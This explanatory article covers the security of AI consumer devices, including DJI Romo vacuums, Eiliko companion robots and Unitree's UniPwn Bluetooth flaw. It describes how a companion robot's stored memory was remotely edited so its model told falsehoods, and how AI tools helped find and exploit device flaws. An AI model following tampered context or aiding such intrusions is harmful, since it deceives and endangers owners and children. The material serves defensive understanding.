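# Security of AI consumer products when the maker does not control every copy

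## What an AI consumer product is and what its maker controls

An AI consumer product is a device or program that a company sells or gives to the public and whose behaviour depends on a machine-learning model, which is software that has learned its task from examples. These products include robot vacuum cleaners, talking toys, security cameras, the personal assistants on phones and laptops, and language models that people download and run on their own computers. The model may run on the device, on a company's server, or partly on both.

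These products exist as thousands or millions of near-identical copies. A copy is one installed instance, such as one vacuum cleaner in one flat, and all the copies in use make up the product's fleet. The maker no longer owns the hardware and cannot enter the homes where it is kept. A hosted model runs only on servers its provider controls, and people reach it over a network. The provider can repair a flaw on those servers, whereas the maker of a consumer product has to get the repair to every copy in the fleet.

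### The parts of a home robot

A hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner that can see and understand speech has a camera, a microphone and a laser that measures distances. Firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, reads these sensors and drives the wheels. A small model on the robot sorts camera images into floor, cable, sock and cat. The model has to run on the robot because a distant server would respond too slowly to steer the wheels. The owner gives orders through a phone app. The app communicates with the robot through the back end, the maker's servers that receive data from devices and send them commands. The robot receives new versions of the firmware and the small model through an update channel.

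Now suppose the owner uses the app at work to ask the robot to clean the kitchen but stay away from the cat's bowl. The app sends the request to the back end, which checks that the account is linked to the robot. The back end forwards the request to a large hosted model, perhaps another company's, which turns it into a room to clean and an area to avoid. The robot receives both and, as it cleans, uploads a map and possibly some pictures. The request has passed through software in four places, and a flaw in any of them could misdirect the robot or expose the pictures.

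Smith and Ingram (2025) stress in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that the model is one component among several in AI systems generally. They add that an attacker who has broken into the surrounding software often finds it more practical to tamper with the AI from there than to compute the finely tuned inputs that academic papers study. Ordinary weaknesses therefore matter a great deal. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists weak passwords, insecure web portals and missing updates as the ways into AI devices, the same as for any smart device. The AI makes a break-in more serious, because these devices collect voice recordings and chat logs and often hold keys to their owner's email or calendar. The centre cites press reports from January 2026 about an AI toy company whose web portal let anyone with a basic login read tens of thousands of children's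 chat logs.

### Six powers of central control

Central control is the maker's ability to do six things across every copy of the product: see how people use it, refuse or limit requests, update the software, roll it back to an earlier version, revoke the access of one user or device, and switch the product off entirely. These powers are easier to reason about separately, because a maker can lose some and keep others.

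The provider of a hosted model has all six, and can use them selectively. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, describes restrictions by user and by capability, including cutting off everyone except a list of approved customers. A developer has almost none of them over downloaded copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a host has, from monitoring to discontinuing the model, and notes that once someone downloads a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. A model that anyone can download, run and change is called an open-weight model. Consumer devices fall between hosted and open-weight models in how much control the maker keeps.

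| Power | Hosted model | Cloud-connected device | Offline device | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See use | Yes | Only what the device sends | No | No |
| Refuse or limit requests | Yes | Yes, if they pass through the back end | Only by limits built in before the sale | Only by licence terms |
| Update | Yes | Yes, when the device connects | Only if the owner installs it by hand | New versions only; old copies remain |
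| Roll back | Yes | Yes, if the firmware permits it | Only by hand | No |
| Revoke access | Yes | Yes, to cloud functions | No | No |
| Switch off | Yes | Cloud functions; the device itself only if its firmware obeys | No | No |

The entries for a cloud-connected device apply only while it is online and running the maker's firmware. If the owner disconnects the robot from Wi-Fi, it becomes an offline device, and the maker may not be able to tell whether the robot is still in use. Makers can build some control into software that runs locally, such as a licence that expires unless the maker renews it, but *Structured access* (2022), an early paper on controlled release of AI, describes such methods as likely to be less secure than their cloud equivalents.

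A maker can also lose control of copies of its model against its will, if the weights leak. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that a developer cannot decommission a model once its weights have leaked or the developer has published them. OpenAI, for example, chose to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

### Signed updates and secure boot

The ability to update a product is itself a security risk, because a robot that installs whatever arrives over the update channel will also install an attacker's software. The usual defense is the signed update, which a device accepts only if it carries the maker's valid cryptographic signature.

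Firmware signing uses a pair of keys. The maker keeps the private key secret and puts the matching public key into every robot at the factory. To release new firmware, the maker computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs that hash with the private key. The robot computes the hash of the file it receives and uses the public key to check the signature against it. If the check fails, the robot discards the file. Someone who takes a robot apart and reads out the public key still can't sign firmware, because that key can only check signatures.

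A device can check more than who signed an update. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, describes a signed "manifest" that accompanies the firmware. A device can use the manifest to check whether the signer has the authority to update it, whether the file is intact, whether the file fits this type of device, and whether it is older than the firmware already running. Old firmware with a security hole that has since been fixed still carries a valid signature, so without the version check an attacker could install it and exploit the hole. The check also restricts the maker, who will generally have to reissue old code under a higher version number to return to it.

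All this protects the firmware only during installation. Malware that gets in by another route might overwrite the firmware later. Secure boot defends against this by checking at start-up that the firmware is the maker's. A small program called the bootloader runs first and verifies the firmware before starting it. Something has to verify the bootloader too, and MITRE's *Hardware-backed Bootloader Authentication* assigns that job to a "hardware root of trust", a protected part of the electronics that holds the keys and signatures for the check. From there, each stage verifies the next before running it.

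Neither mechanism inspects what the software does, so firmware with a bug or a backdoor passes as long as the maker signed it. *Device Secure Boot*, a guide from the industry body IoT Security Foundation, warns that a compromised key puts every device that uses it at risk unless the maker has a secure way to replace it. Burning the start-up code into write-once memory prevents tampering, but it also prevents anyone from fixing bugs in that code. All of these protections add cost to products with very tight margins.

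### Two threat models

A threat model is a description of what needs protecting, from whom, what the attacker can reach and what the defender can do. The two situations compare as follows.

| | Hosted model | Copies in people's homes |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Weights, users' data, the service itself | The same on the maker's servers; also pictures and sound from the home, linked accounts, the home network, keys and models on the device, and the safety of people near a machine that moves |
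| Attackers | Users, outside intruders, insiders | The same, plus the owner, a thief, a second-hand buyer, and anyone who handled the device before the sale |
| Points of entry | Text and files sent to the model, accounts, staff logins, suppliers' software | The same, plus default passwords, radio links, the update channel, debug connectors and storage chips |
| Recovery | Repair the servers, close accounts, restore an earlier version | Send an update and wait, ask owners to act, or replace the hardware |

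The biggest difference between a consumer product and a hosted model is that an attacker can physically possess the product. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of models that run on devices, sorts attackers by what they can access. The least equipped can only choose inputs and watch outputs. Others control some of the software around the model. An attacker who holds the device can read its storage, connect to its debug ports, or measure its power consumption and radio emissions for traces of secret keys and weights. One with a laboratory can open the chips. Most outsiders attacking a hosted model start with inputs and outputs and have to break into a data centre or its software to get further, whereas anyone can get physical access to a consumer product by buying one.

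For many purposes, it is odd to list a device's owner among the attackers. People change the software on their own devices to repair them, to stop them from sending data to the maker, or because they enjoy it. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025) surveyed 200 connected devices and found that commercial firmware tends to offer automatic, better-protected updates but little freedom to customise, while open-source firmware offers that freedom but often lacks automatic updates and protection against rollback. A lock that stops a thief from replacing the firmware also stops the owner. Makers have a reasonable case for the lock, because what someone learns from taking apart their own robot may work on everyone else's.

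### Identical copies, identical flaws

A software flaw is present in every copy that runs the same version. If the maker also gave every unit the same password or secret key, someone who extracts it from one device has it for all the others.

An attacker who buys one device and extracts its model can use it to prepare attacks on other people's devices. These attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as pictures, with small changes that make a model misread them. Without a copy of the model, the attacker has to guess which changes will work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, tested existing defences on a small neural network. Several gave some protection when the attacker lacked the model, but nearly all failed when the attacker had an identical copy. Only retraining the model with different settings still helped, and that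 is expensive to do for each customer. The researchers propose giving every user a disguised variant of the model, which cut the success of such attacks by about 49% on average, though many still succeeded. Oesch and colleagues add that varying the model does not protect against a shared credential or a bug in the common firmware.

Flaws also spread across product lines, because makers reuse code. Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran 54 publicly known attacks against 3,569 firmware versions from 566 router and camera models in *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*. They found 467 combinations of device and attack that worked, and nobody had publicly reported 422 of them. For one flaw in Netgear routers, they compiled a list of 15 affected models, one of which received a patch. Attackers can also try known attacks on other models, and they don't need to test every model to find one that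 is vulnerable.

Uniformity makes it easier to compromise many devices at once. A botnet is a collection of compromised devices that someone other than their owners uses together, for example to flood a website with traffic. The best-known one, Mirai, scanned the internet for devices with default passwords and unpatched services. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, its descendants still recruit home routers, video recorders and cameras in much the same way. An August 2026 report listed on the *Media Coverage* page of Shadowserver, a group that monitors internet threats, describes a botnet called Dysphoria with about 296,000 compromised devices. A worm, which is malware that copies itself from one machine to another without a person's help, spreads easily among identical machines because the method that worked on the first works on the next.

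Central control is the natural defence here because it lets one party repair every copy, but that also makes it a target. An intruder who takes over the back end or the signing key gains the maker's powers without breaking into any home. In 2021 hackers got into Verkada, a security-camera company that had neglected basic protections such as strong, unique passwords. Oesch and colleagues report that this gave them access to 150,000 live customer cameras. DJI's Romo vacuum cleaners later had a similar failure, in which one login gave access to every device. Giving up central control would remove this target but leave the flaws in place. A maker can instead reduce the danger by giving each device its own credentials with narrow authority and ensuring that no device can sign software for the others.

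### How long a flaw stays open

How much the update channel is worth depends on how fast copies actually update. A simple model gives a feel for it. Let N be the number of copies with a flaw, and let the maker release a fix on day zero. A share f of the copies never gets the fix, because they are offline, too old, or nobody presses the button. The others update gradually, and h is the half-life, the time in which half of those still waiting do so. After t days the number of unpatched copies is

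N[f + (1 − f)2^(−t/h)]

In an illustrative case, a product has a million copies, a fifth of them are never updated, and the rest update with a half-life of 30 days. After 90 days, or three half-lives, one eighth of the 800,000 copies that will eventually update have not yet done so. Those 100,000 copies and the 200,000 that never update leave 300,000 unpatched. Halving the half-life to 15 days would reduce that total to 212,500. Keeping the 30-day half-life but halving the share that is never updated to 10% would give the same total on that day. After a year, however, about 200,000 copies would remain unpatched in the first case and 100,000 in the second. Faster updates reduce the number of unpatched copies early on, but the long-run number depends only on the share that is never updated.

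If the flaw had been in the back end or the hosted model, the maker could have changed its own servers. Once the change reached every server, the number of exposed copies would have fallen from a million to zero without any owner doing anything. Such changes can be slow. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports that the operator of a very large data-centre network used to need over 60 days to bring new firmware to 90% of its network cards, and later cut a full rollout to under four weeks. But f can still go to zero, because the operator can enter the buildings that house those machines.

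Most measured update rates for consumer devices are slower than the one in the illustration. Apple released iOS 26, a major version of the iPhone's operating system, on 15 September 2025. After 150 days, 66% of iPhones ran it, according to 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026). On 7 June 2026, after 265 days, 79% did, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026). The formula fits both points if f is about 15% and h is about 70 days, which would leave half of the imaginary million open after 90 days. But two points can't test a formula with two unknowns, and people may put off a major version longer than a small security fix. The figures also cover only phones that used Apple's App Store on the day of the count, so they leave out phones that nobody was using.

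Phones are probably the favourable case, yet *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk* (Jungco, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Android devices no longer receive critical security updates. With f at 0.4, the illustrative fleet would have 475,000 open copies after 90 days. In a survey of 3,242 broadband users described in *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?* (Stahie, 2025), 84% said they had never updated their router, though some routers update themselves without anyone noticing. Even organisations with staff for the job take a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, according to Verizon research reported by CyberScoop.

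Carelessness explains only part of this. In *Am I Just Dumb?*, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people in the Netherlands to check for updates on six bestselling smart devices, including an Amazon speaker and a TP-Link camera. Automatic updates would have made this task unnecessary. Every device had an update page users could reach, but fewer than half of the 84 attempts established whether the firmware was current, and participants tended to blame themselves.

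The formula also measures time from the release of the fix, which can come late. Android is built on Linux, whose developers publish their repairs openly. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) traced a small set of these repairs, covering eight pairings of flaw and phone model, and found that they took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones. During that time, owners have no fix to install, but an attacker can read the published repair and see what was wrong.

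Some products never get a fix, so for them f is 1. Tay and colleagues found 181 router and camera models that, even on the latest firmware, were vulnerable to attacks nobody had reported for those models. An internet scan found more than 1.04 million active devices matching them. Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers* notes that such equipment often stays in service for six, eight or ten years, long after many makers have stopped supporting it. The EU Cyber Resilience Act now partly determines how long makers must provide that support in Europe.

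## DJI Romo vacuums and Eiliko robots: one login that reached every device

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Spain who wanted to steer his own robot vacuum cleaner, found that he could reach about 7,000 others. The vacuum was a Romo, the first from the Chinese drone maker DJI, and the flaw was on DJI's servers. In October The Verge, a technology news site, reported that Azdoufal had also got into the servers of Energize Lab, whose small Eiliko robots chat with children and adults. He could read what people had told a robot and change how it behaved. Both companies controlled their fleets centrally, so a single flaw exposed every customer.

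### Driving a vacuum with a game controller

Azdoufal, whom TechSpot describes as head of AI at a company that manages holiday properties, wanted to drive his new Romo with a PlayStation controller. To write an app for this, he had to know how DJI's app communicated with DJI's servers. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, helped him reverse-engineer DJI's app, or work out how it operates from the finished software. He also extracted a token, a piece of data that a program presents to a server to prove who its user is. The token should have covered only his own vacuum, but DJI's servers accepted it for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*).

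Azdoufal took this to a journalist instead of exploiting it. According to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, he could drive the robots, look and listen through their cameras and microphones, and watch them map each room until he had a floor plan of the whole home. The blog exde601e (2026) quotes the same report on a live demonstration in which thousands of robots sent data every three seconds, including their serial numbers and the rooms they were cleaning. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* reports that, with one 14-digit serial number, he picked out a Verge journalist's robot, saw that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left, and produced an accurate map of the house from another country.

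Reports differ on how many devices he reached. Most, including Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, give about 7,000 vacuums, but TechSpot puts the total at more than 10,000. Its total may include other DJI products, since the article also mentions other connected devices.

### Authentication without authorisation

A server that receives a request has to establish who is asking, which is authentication, and what that person may see or do, which is authorisation. A hotel authenticates a guest by checking a passport and authorises them by issuing a key card that opens only their room. DJI's servers authenticated Azdoufal correctly, because his token was genuine and he had not stolen it or guessed a password. But they failed at authorisation, because they let him use that token to reach every device, not just his own.

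The flaw was in DJI's message broker, a server that passes messages between devices and the programs that use their data. A home router normally blocks connections that start from outside, so a phone away from home can't contact the vacuum directly. Instead, the vacuum and the phone each open a connection to the broker. The vacuum publishes its messages under named headings, called "topics" in MQTT, the protocol DJI used. One topic might carry a particular vacuum's battery level and another its map. When a program subscribes to a topic, the broker sends it each new message published there. The app sends commands the same way, for example by publishing an order to start cleaning under a topic the vacuum subscribes to.

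A program can also subscribe with a wildcard, a pattern that matches many topics at once. The maker may use one to collect error reports from the entire fleet. A customer's app needs only the topics of that customer's own vacuum, so the broker should limit each login to those. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that DJI's broker had no access rules for topics, so anyone with a valid login could subscribe to everything. Publishing needs separate rules, because permission to read a vacuum's battery level should not include permission to drive it.

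Encryption did not prevent any of this, although TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* reports that the encryption of DJI's communications was intact. This encryption protects a message from eavesdroppers between the vacuum and the broker, which then decrypts the message and sends it, over another encrypted connection, to every subscriber. Azdoufal was a subscriber, so he received other people's data in readable form. Similarly, a PIN protects a video stream only if the server checks it before releasing the video. TweakTown's *Thousands of DJI vacuums hacked across 24 countries, remote access* (2026) reports that Azdoufal could bypass a device's PIN by entering a 14-digit code.

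DJI could have encrypted the video so that only the owner's phone could decrypt it. A subscriber with too many rights would then have received data he couldn't read. The encryption would also have kept out the maker's own staff, who, as TechSpot points out, can hold the same access that Azdoufal found by accident. But the maker's servers could then no longer process the video, as some AI features require.

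### A repair that owners did not have to install

According to TweakTown, DJI said it was already rolling out a fix when Azdoufal reported the flaw but had not yet deployed it across its network. Semafor's *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026) reported on 23 February that DJI had fixed the problem, but TechRadar reported that DJI was still patching. These accounts may refer to different flaws, since TechSpot mentions further weaknesses in the Romo, one of which The Verge withheld.

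The missing rules belonged on the broker, so owners had nothing to install, and f, the share of copies that never get a fix, was zero. But if someone found the flaw before Azdoufal and copied floor plans or recordings, fixing the server could not retrieve them. The vacuums would probably show no sign of the copying, because it would have happened on the broker, and only DJI can check the broker's logs.

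SharkNinja, which makes Shark vacuums, had a similar flaw that summer. Each vacuum had its own digital certificate for connecting to Amazon's cloud service, as it should, but anyone who had one could use it to send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how a researcher known as tokay0 took the certificate from one vacuum he had bought and used it to control another he had bought. On models with the right hardware, he could get the live camera feed, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

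Mirchandani (2026) reported on 20 July 2026, in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, that the flaw was still open. The researcher's own record dates the patch to the same day. SharkNinja patched the flaw in its cloud, so owners again had nothing to install. Press coverage may have sped up the patch, and the company may have known about the flaw for some time before then.

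Bondu, a maker of AI stuffed animals and apparently the toy company in the Isle of Man centre's warning, had an even simpler failure in January 2026. Thacker (2026), in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, recounts that he and a fellow researcher logged in to the company's admin panel with their ordinary Google accounts. Google confirmed who they were, but Bondu's panel did not check whether they were authorized to use it. They could read every conversation any child had had with the toy, along with children's names and birth dates, relatives' names, and the goals parents had set for their child. Bondu later confirmed that the panel had exposed more than 50,000 chat transcripts before the company took it offline, according to PhoneArena's *Researchers find that a new children's AI toy might be putting them*.

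### What people had told their Eiliko

Azdoufal's second discovery gave him access to more intimate data than floor plans: 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet of 68,000 Eiliko robots. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children, and the largest share of it came from the United States. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises The Verge's investigation.

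Energize Lab's service had analysed the conversations to build a profile of each user, with name, age, birthday, occupation, relationships and personality traits. Azdoufal said the profiles were stored alongside email addresses, IP addresses and a searchable database of what people had said. The profile of a 52-year-old customer service worker recorded that she "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated". A fraudster could otherwise spend weeks trying to learn this about a stranger. To demonstrate the search, Azdoufal entered "suicide" and retrieved passages from users who had asked about death.

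AI made this leak worse than a leak of raw recordings would have been, because software had already reduced 13 million conversations to short descriptions of each person's weaknesses. Few intruders would read that many conversations themselves. The service gave even less protection to photographs of children and short audio recordings, including one with a baby crying in the background. It kept them at web addresses that anyone could open.

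The Verge also tested whether a new customer's conversations were exposed. A reporter bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. When the reporter asked whether it shared what it heard, the robot answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the complete transcript within minutes.

### Changing a companion's memory from a distance

A language model does not by itself remember earlier conversations, so the software around it saves notes about the user in a database. Each time the robot answers, the software gives the model those notes, the maker's instructions and the user's latest words. Thacker found this arrangement at Bondu, which kept a child's previous conversations to give the model more context. Anyone who can edit the saved text can change how the robot talks without changing the model's weights or the robot's firmware. Signed updates and secure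 boot do not prevent this, because the firmware is still as the maker signed it.

The attack on the reporter's Eiliko fits this pattern. Azdoufal remotely edited the robot's memory and adjusted how its model answered. The robot then called the reporter Martha, said that a car accident had killed the reporter's parents, and insisted that the Earth is flat. When the reporter objected that a teacher had taught otherwise, the robot answered that the teacher was wrong and that it had checked the matter itself. Azdoufal changed the stored settings directly, so this attack differs from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

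Some safeguards still worked. When the reporter asked about getting into a stranger's car, the robot advised against it. When asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about the topic. TechSpot counts both answers as successes, though the second avoids the question. A likely reason the safeguards held is that a model's answers depend on its training as well as the text it receives, and editing a database doesn't change the training.

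Two questions are a small test, however. When the reporter later put the robot back online at Azdoufal's request, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. A child who has talked to a robot for months may trust it more than a web page, so the ability to change what it says is at least as worrying as the ability to read the transcripts.

TechSpot reports that Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed data. An owner can't repair the company's servers or delete the data stored on them. Disconnecting the robot from Wi-Fi stops further remote changes, but a companion that relies on a hosted model can't converse offline.

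### One robot and the whole fleet

Reports of these cases tend to run together what a researcher did and what he could have done. The table separates them.

| Product | What the researcher demonstrated | What he did not test |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | Live data from thousands of vacuums; a map of one journalist's home; by his account, camera and microphone access in a trial with a friend | Watching or driving thousands of vacuums at once |
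| Shark | Control of a second vacuum that he owned; about 674,000 serial numbers in one cloud region that gave a reply linked to the command feature | Control of those 674,000 vacuums |
| Eiliko | Access to 13 million stored conversations; changes to the memory and answers of one reporter's robot | The same changes across the fleet |

Azdoufal said that an attacker could alter every Eiliko at once. This is plausible, because a server that lets a stranger edit one owner's record without checking ownership will probably let him edit others. But a mass change might hit limits on the number of requests or set off an alarm that a single change would not. A responsible researcher can't settle the question by experiment, because that would mean altering robots in 68,000 households.

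Criminals would have a financial motive to take control of a company's devices. In *Thought for the week*, an opinion piece on the Romo case, the lawyer Hengesbaugh imagines extortionists threatening to turn off a company's thermostats in customers' homes in winter unless it pays. This is speculation, and Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw. But such extortion would require little more than command access to a fleet, and a company might pay in response to a credible threat alone.

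### Whether AI has removed the need for skill

Azdoufal had an AI assistant, and Lichtenberg argues that such tools make it much easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a study from March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues make the stronger claim that anyone with access to current AI tools can now automate attacks on robots that used to require deep specialist knowledge. They tried CAI, an open-source hacking tool, on a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner, and reported 38 vulnerabilities. Several of them work for Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that develops CAI.

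The lawnmower, a Hookii Neomow, had a cruder version of the Romo's problem. A maintenance service on the mower gave anyone on the same local network full control without a password. CAI also found a login for Hookii's message broker in the mower's files, and every mower in the fleet used the same one. The broker's administrator account still had its default password. The researchers used that account to list 267 connected mowers, and they report that they could have sent commands to any of them.

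They also noticed an outside client that had stayed connected to the broker for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. It might have belonged to a contractor or to someone who had tried the default password before them.

The other two robots had weaknesses that an attacker could use from nearby. The Hypershell X exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk, accepted Bluetooth connections from anyone in range, and its commands include motor control. Its firmware updates carried a checksum instead of a signature. A checksum detects accidental damage, but an attacker who alters the file can compute a new one. The researchers suspected that a fault in the code could reverse a motor setting, but they did not confirm this with a working attack.

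The window cleaner, a HOBOT S7 Pro, also accepted Bluetooth commands from strangers and firmware data without checking a signature. Its Bluetooth module has a range of up to about 70 metres. Someone within that distance might be able to switch off the suction while the robot is on a window, though the researchers do not report trying this.

These findings are good evidence about the robots but weaker evidence that skill no longer matters. In the study's summary, the researchers estimate that finding the flaws would take months of human effort, but in the discussion they estimate 33 hours of expert work, compared with about 7 hours with CAI. The second estimate makes CAI nearly five times faster, though the researchers describe the figures as approximate and not as controlled measurements. They also report that an independent human-led team obtained similar results for the exoskeleton in about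 5 hours.

Human operators also guided the assessments, and the lead author had already written a manual on hacking robots and a doctoral thesis on the subject. Someone with that background can tell which of the tool's suggestions are worth pursuing. To show that anyone could hack these robots with CAI, the researchers would have had to compare beginners who used it with beginners who had no such tool. Alias Robotics has a stake in the conclusion, since it also develops the Robot Immune System, a defensive product that the paper proposes to extend with AI.

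The flaws were also easy ones. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that missing logins and default passwords do not call for sophisticated attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, a post by a well-known security expert, was unsurprised by the Romo case: "The IoT is horribly insecure, but we already knew that." (IoT, the internet of things, is the usual name for connected devices.)

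Azdoufal's case is arguably a better test than the study, because he used a general-purpose coding assistant and was not trying to break into anything. But he is a software engineer who works in AI and knew enough to build an app and recognise what its data meant. Together, the evidence supports the more modest claim that a competent programmer can now do work that used to take a specialist in robot security.

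Even that may soon be out of date, because the tools have improved since the spring. Modern Robotics reports that in December 2026 Anthropic showed its Claude models finding 11 of 21 known historical bugs when given the code and no hints, as well as new flaws in macOS and Linux. Those tests used source code, which most robot makers keep private, though CAI made considerable progress using the makers' phone apps.

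Makers can run the same tools on their own products before selling them, so easier discovery need not favour attackers, but much depends on whether makers repair the flaws people find. When the researchers wrote to Hypershell, the company replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". A database of publicly disclosed flaws, launched in December 2026 by a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, suggests the problem is wider. According to Modern Robotics, the database had confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of 255 robot-specific flaws (about 50%), compared with 90% for AI software. The true share for robots could be higher, because some makers may repair flaws without announcing it.

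### Captured control and absent control

Central control is absent when nobody can reach the copies, as with an offline robot or a downloaded model. It can also be captured, which means that outsiders can use some of the maker's powers. This happened to DJI, SharkNinja and Energize Lab, which could reach all of their devices. Azdoufal could use DJI's broker to see how people used their vacuums and to send commands to the vacuums. He could also use Energize Lab's servers to rewrite a robot's behaviour, which is a kind of update.

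A maker can regain control that an outsider has captured, because it still owns the servers and can end the outsider's access to the whole fleet by adding the missing check. A maker that has no control over the copies usually has no such remedy. But an attacker who captures the maker's control can harm every customer in the same hour, while one who faces scattered copies has to find a way into each.

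Home robots had security flaws before the Romo. At DEF CON in 2024, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed that an attacker could hijack Ecovacs home robots over Bluetooth and turn on their cameras and microphones, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. Bluetooth has a short range, so an attacker starting that way has to get near a robot first, whereas Azdoufal could reach Romos from his home in Spain.

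Makers can reduce what an intruder gains by giving up powers they don't need. Energize Lab's service had to process users' words to answer them, but it didn't have to keep 13 million conversations in a searchable database. A vacuum can store its map locally and send it only to the owner's phone, encrypted so that the broker can't read it. The maker would learn less about how people use the product but could still repair it. Makers could also require a second employee to approve commands that affect the whole fleet, and have their servers limit how many robots one account can change in an hour.

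None of these measures would have stopped the Bluetooth attacks, which reach the robot directly. Most such attacks affect one robot at a time, but a Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's humanoid robots could let one infected robot infect others.

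## Unitree robots: a flaw that can spread from machine to machine

Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published this flaw, which they called UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. It gave anyone within Bluetooth range full control of four robot models from the Chinese company Unitree: the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) described it as the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid known to the magazine. Researchers focus on Unitree largely because its robots are easy to buy and fairly cheap, which is also why people around the world use them.

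### A Wi-Fi password that could contain commands

A new Unitree robot has no keyboard for typing in the owner's Wi-Fi password, so a phone can send it the network's name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. UniPwn exploits three weaknesses in this set-up step.

The robot accepts only encrypted set-up messages, but Unitree built the same secret key into every unit. Makris posted the key material online in July, so by September anyone could write messages the robots would decrypt.

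The robot then looks in the decrypted message for one fixed word, the same on every robot, to check whether the sender is an authorised user. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a disclosure by a hackers' group, concludes that this amounts to no authentication, because someone who has the key needs nothing else.

Finally, the robot inserts the network name and password into a line of text and passes that line to a program that runs commands. It doesn't check that the inserted text is only a name and a password. In an attack called command injection, an attacker can send a "password" containing punctuation that the program treats as the end of the password, followed by a command. The robot runs the command as root, the account that can read and change everything on the computer.

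Fixing only one weakness would not have been enough. AHA! points out that a proper login would keep strangers out, but any authorised user, such as a student allowed to change a lab robot's Wi-Fi settings, could still become root. Fixing only the command injection would still have let strangers move the robot onto their own Wi-Fi network.

### Why a shared key opens every robot

An attacker can use the Bluetooth key, unlike the public key that checks signed updates, because the same secret both encrypts and decrypts. Every robot that reads the messages must contain it, so anyone who extracts it from one robot can write valid messages to all of them. A September 2025 paper by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, including Makris and Finisterre, lists the R1 humanoid and the other four models as using the same key. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity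 agency, a flaw in the robot dogs can easily appear in the humanoids too because all Unitree's firmware descends from one codebase.

If each robot had its own key, someone who took a robot apart would learn only the key to that robot. The maker would need to get each key to the right owner. It could print the key on a card in the box, or have a server release it after checking who owns the robot. Both options cost more than using one key for all robots, and the server would have to verify ownership correctly.

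A shared key is also hard to withdraw. The maker has to send new firmware to every robot, and until all of them have updated, the phone app must either keep using the old key or stop working with the robots that haven't.

### Infection without a server

A flaw is "wormable" if a worm can use it to spread. UniPwn is wormable because the attack needs no action from the robot's owner, the attacker gains enough control to install the attacking program, and every robot has the radio needed to attack the next one. Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could search for others in range and take them over, building a botnet.

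When Azdoufal reached other people's Romos, every message passed through DJI's broker, where DJI could have logged or refused it. Unitree robots can send Bluetooth messages directly to each other, so neither Unitree's servers nor the owner's router can see or stop them. A robot that its owner has kept off the internet for safety can still be infected, and it is then harder to repair because it doesn't receive updates automatically.

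Malware might also prevent the repair. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could add a program to the robot's start-up routine, and that this program could send out data and block firmware updates without the owner noticing. Secure boot would help only if its checks covered the files the attacker had changed.

AHA! describes a hypothetical case in which police send a robot into a hostage situation. The hostage-taker takes control of it over Bluetooth and walks it back towards the other robots, which it infects as they come into range. Nottinghamshire Police in England were testing a Go2, and Makris says the force ignored an attempt to warn it before publication.

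### A year of repairs

The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!'s timeline, the company indicated in July that a fix might take years, and IEEE Spectrum reports that it then stopped replying. The researchers published in September without a fix, which warned owners but also showed everyone else how to exploit the flaw. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! checked recent updates on 7 October and found that they did not address the flaw.

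In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. He added that owners need to hack the robot to "secure it for real."

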